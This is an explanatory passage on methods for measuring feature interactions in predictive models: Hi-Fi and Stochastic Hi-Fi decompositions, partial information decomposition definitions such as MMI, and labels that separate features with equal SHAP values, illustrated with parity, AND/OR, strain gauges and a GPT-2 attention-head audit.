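Aghilar and colleagues prefer to give each feature three numbers. They adapted a method called Hi-Fi, which physicists published in 2025. It measures how much a feature reduces the prediction error when added to each possible set $C$ of other features. Write $\Delta(C)$ for that reduction and $\Delta(\emptyset)$ for the reduction when no other feature is known. The unique, redundant and synergistic parts are

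$$U = \min_C \Delta(C) \qquad R = \Delta(\emptyset) - U \qquad S = \max_C \Delta(C) - \Delta(\emptyset)$$

For parity, a feature reduces the error only when the other two are already known, so $U = 0$, $R = 0$ and $S = ½$ for all three features.

The ½ depends on how the method handles missing features. Hi-Fi refits the model for every set of features, while Aghilar and colleagues' version, Stochastic Hi-Fi, keeps the trained model and replaces the missing features with random values. The model then outputs 0 or 1 and is wrong half the time, so its average squared error is ½. A refitted model would predict ½ every time, with an average squared error of ¼, so its synergistic part would be ¼, which is the entire variance of the target.

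These profiles don't distinguish a triple from a pair, because each feature also has the profile (0, 0, ½) for the XOR of two coin tosses. Hi-Fi doesn't separate interaction from shared noise, either. Measured in $R^2$, each strain gauge has a unique part of 0.01, no redundant part and a synergistic part of 0.98.

Stochastic Hi-Fi gives very different numbers for the gauges. Replacing both readings with a pair from another row gives an average squared error of 2, because the drift still cancels. Replacing only one raises the error to 50.5, because the drifts no longer match. Knowing one sensor's reading therefore seems to make the prediction much worse, and the average profile is $U = -48.5$, $R = 0$ and $S = 99$. As with ablation, these numbers mostly reflect the size of the drift.

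Keeping the trained model is still useful for auditing it. Aghilar and colleagues tested all 1,024 subsets of ten attention heads (components that move information between words) in the language model GPT-2 on completing a sentence with the correct name. One head had a score of −0.02 by itself but a synergistic part of 0.46, so testing heads one at a time would have missed its role.

### Measuring joint effects in bits

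Partial information decomposition also divides predictive power into unique, redundant and synergistic parts, but it measures them in bits of information. One bit is the information needed to settle a fair coin toss. For normally distributed variables, a set of features with explained variance $R^2$ carries

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1 - R^2}$$

bits about the target. A perfect prediction of a continuous target would give infinitely many bits, so suppose the strain gauges' target includes a little measurement noise, with a variance of 0.01. Each gauge then carries 0.0071 bits, and the two together carry 3.33 bits.

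Writing $U_1$ and $U_2$ for the unique parts, $R$ for the redundant part and $S$ for the synergistic part, the decomposition has to satisfy

$$I_1 = U_1 + R \qquad I_2 = U_2 + R \qquad I_{12} = U_1 + U_2 + R + S$$

There are four unknowns and only three equations, so the answer depends on an additional definition, usually of redundancy. For the gauges, the choice of definition makes little difference. Redundancy cannot exceed the 0.0071 bits that each gauge carries, so the synergistic part must be between 3.315 and 3.322 bits. If one feature carries no information by itself, like the empty weight at the depot, redundancy must be zero and every definition without negative parts gives the same result.

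The definitions disagree when each feature is informative alone. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) compares them on the AND function, which is 1 only if two independent coin tosses are both 1. Each toss alone carries 0.311 bits about the output, and the two together carry 0.811 bits.

| Definition | Redundant | Unique to each toss | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi, measured in bits | 0 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
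| $I_{\text{dep}}$ | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Minimum mutual information (MMI) | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |

MMI assumes that whatever the less informative feature reveals, the other reveals too. Hi-Fi counts information as unique if a feature provides it both alone and in addition to the other feature. Van Santen and colleagues prove that Hi-Fi always gives the smallest redundancy and synergy possible without making any part negative, and that MMI gives the largest. They consider both measures defensible for AND, because the three totals don't show whether the tosses reveal the same thing.

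The choice can change a study's conclusions. Van Santen and colleagues simulated yes-or-no targets whose log-odds were the sum of two features' effects. MMI gave positive synergy in 86 percent of these cases. In 46 percent, it did so even though the features carried no more information together than the sum of what each carried alone. A large MMI synergy is therefore weak evidence that combining two features adds information beyond what they carry separately.

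Hi-Fi has the opposite weakness. Suppose two sources share one coin toss, each also has a private toss, and the target consists of the shared toss and the XOR of the private ones. One bit is redundant and one is synergistic, but each source alone carries one bit about the target and together they carry two. Hi-Fi uses only these totals, so it gives zero for both redundancy and synergy. The same offsetting hid the interaction in König and colleagues' example.

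Van Santen and colleagues uncover such cases by constructing the most random distribution that preserves the relation within each pair of variables, counting the target as a variable. Any additional structure in the real data must involve all three variables at once. For XOR, this three-way part is the full bit. For jointly normal variables, it is zero because correlations determine the whole distribution. All of the gauges' synergy therefore comes from relations between pairs. They point out that net synergy among normal variables is the same as suppression in regression.

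This split doesn't always agree with DIP. For example, the AND function has no three-way part, because the relations within pairs of variables already determine it. But the best additive model of its 0/1 values has an $R^2$ of ⅔, and DIP counts the remaining third as interaction. So AND contains an interaction if we define interaction by the prediction formula, but not if we define it by the joint distribution.

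### Equal SHAP values, different roles

An interaction can also affect individual predictions in different ways. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* classifies each feature's role by comparing three effects on the model's output: the effect of the feature alone, its effect when the other features are known, and the effect of the other features without it. The result is one of six labels:

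- *Inactive* features have no relevant effect.
- *Standalone* features have the same effect alone and in context.
- *Amplified* features have a stronger effect in context.
- *Redundant* features lose their effect because the others already supply it.
- *Gated* features lose their effect because the others switch it off.
- *Reversed* features have the opposite effect in context.

The article's main example compares OR with AND. For two independent inputs that are each high half the time, we can calculate all the scores of $x_1$.

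| | OR, both inputs high | AND, only $x_1$ high |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value of $x_1$ | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Interaction score of the pair | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Effect of $x_1$ alone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Effect of $x_1$ in context | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of $x_2$ alone | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Label for $x_1$ | redundant | gated |

The SHAP value and the interaction score are the same in both cases. Only the effect of $x_2$ shows that $x_2$ replaces $x_1$ under OR and blocks it under AND.

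The study then looked for this problem in random forests trained on four real data sets. It compared pairs of SHAP values that had the same sign and were within 10 percent of each other. The share of pairs whose features had different labels ranged from 45 percent for medical insurance to 57 percent for California house prices. In two predictions of wine quality, for example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175, but it was labeled standalone in one and amplified in the other.

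Some of these differences could be labeling errors. In simulations with known answers, the method identified 98 percent of amplified features but only about 75 percent of gated and redundant ones. The comparison on real data used only the more reliable labels, which should reduce but not eliminate these errors. Applying the same rules to Shapley interaction scores worked about equally well, so the labels don't require a new way of measuring effects.

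Shared noise doesn't show up in the labels, because a feature in an additive model has the same effect whatever the other features are. With the two strain gauges, sensor 2 would be labeled standalone in almost every prediction. That label fits the formula, which subtracts sensor 2's reading regardless of sensor 1's, but sensor 2 alone explains only 1 percent of the target's variance.
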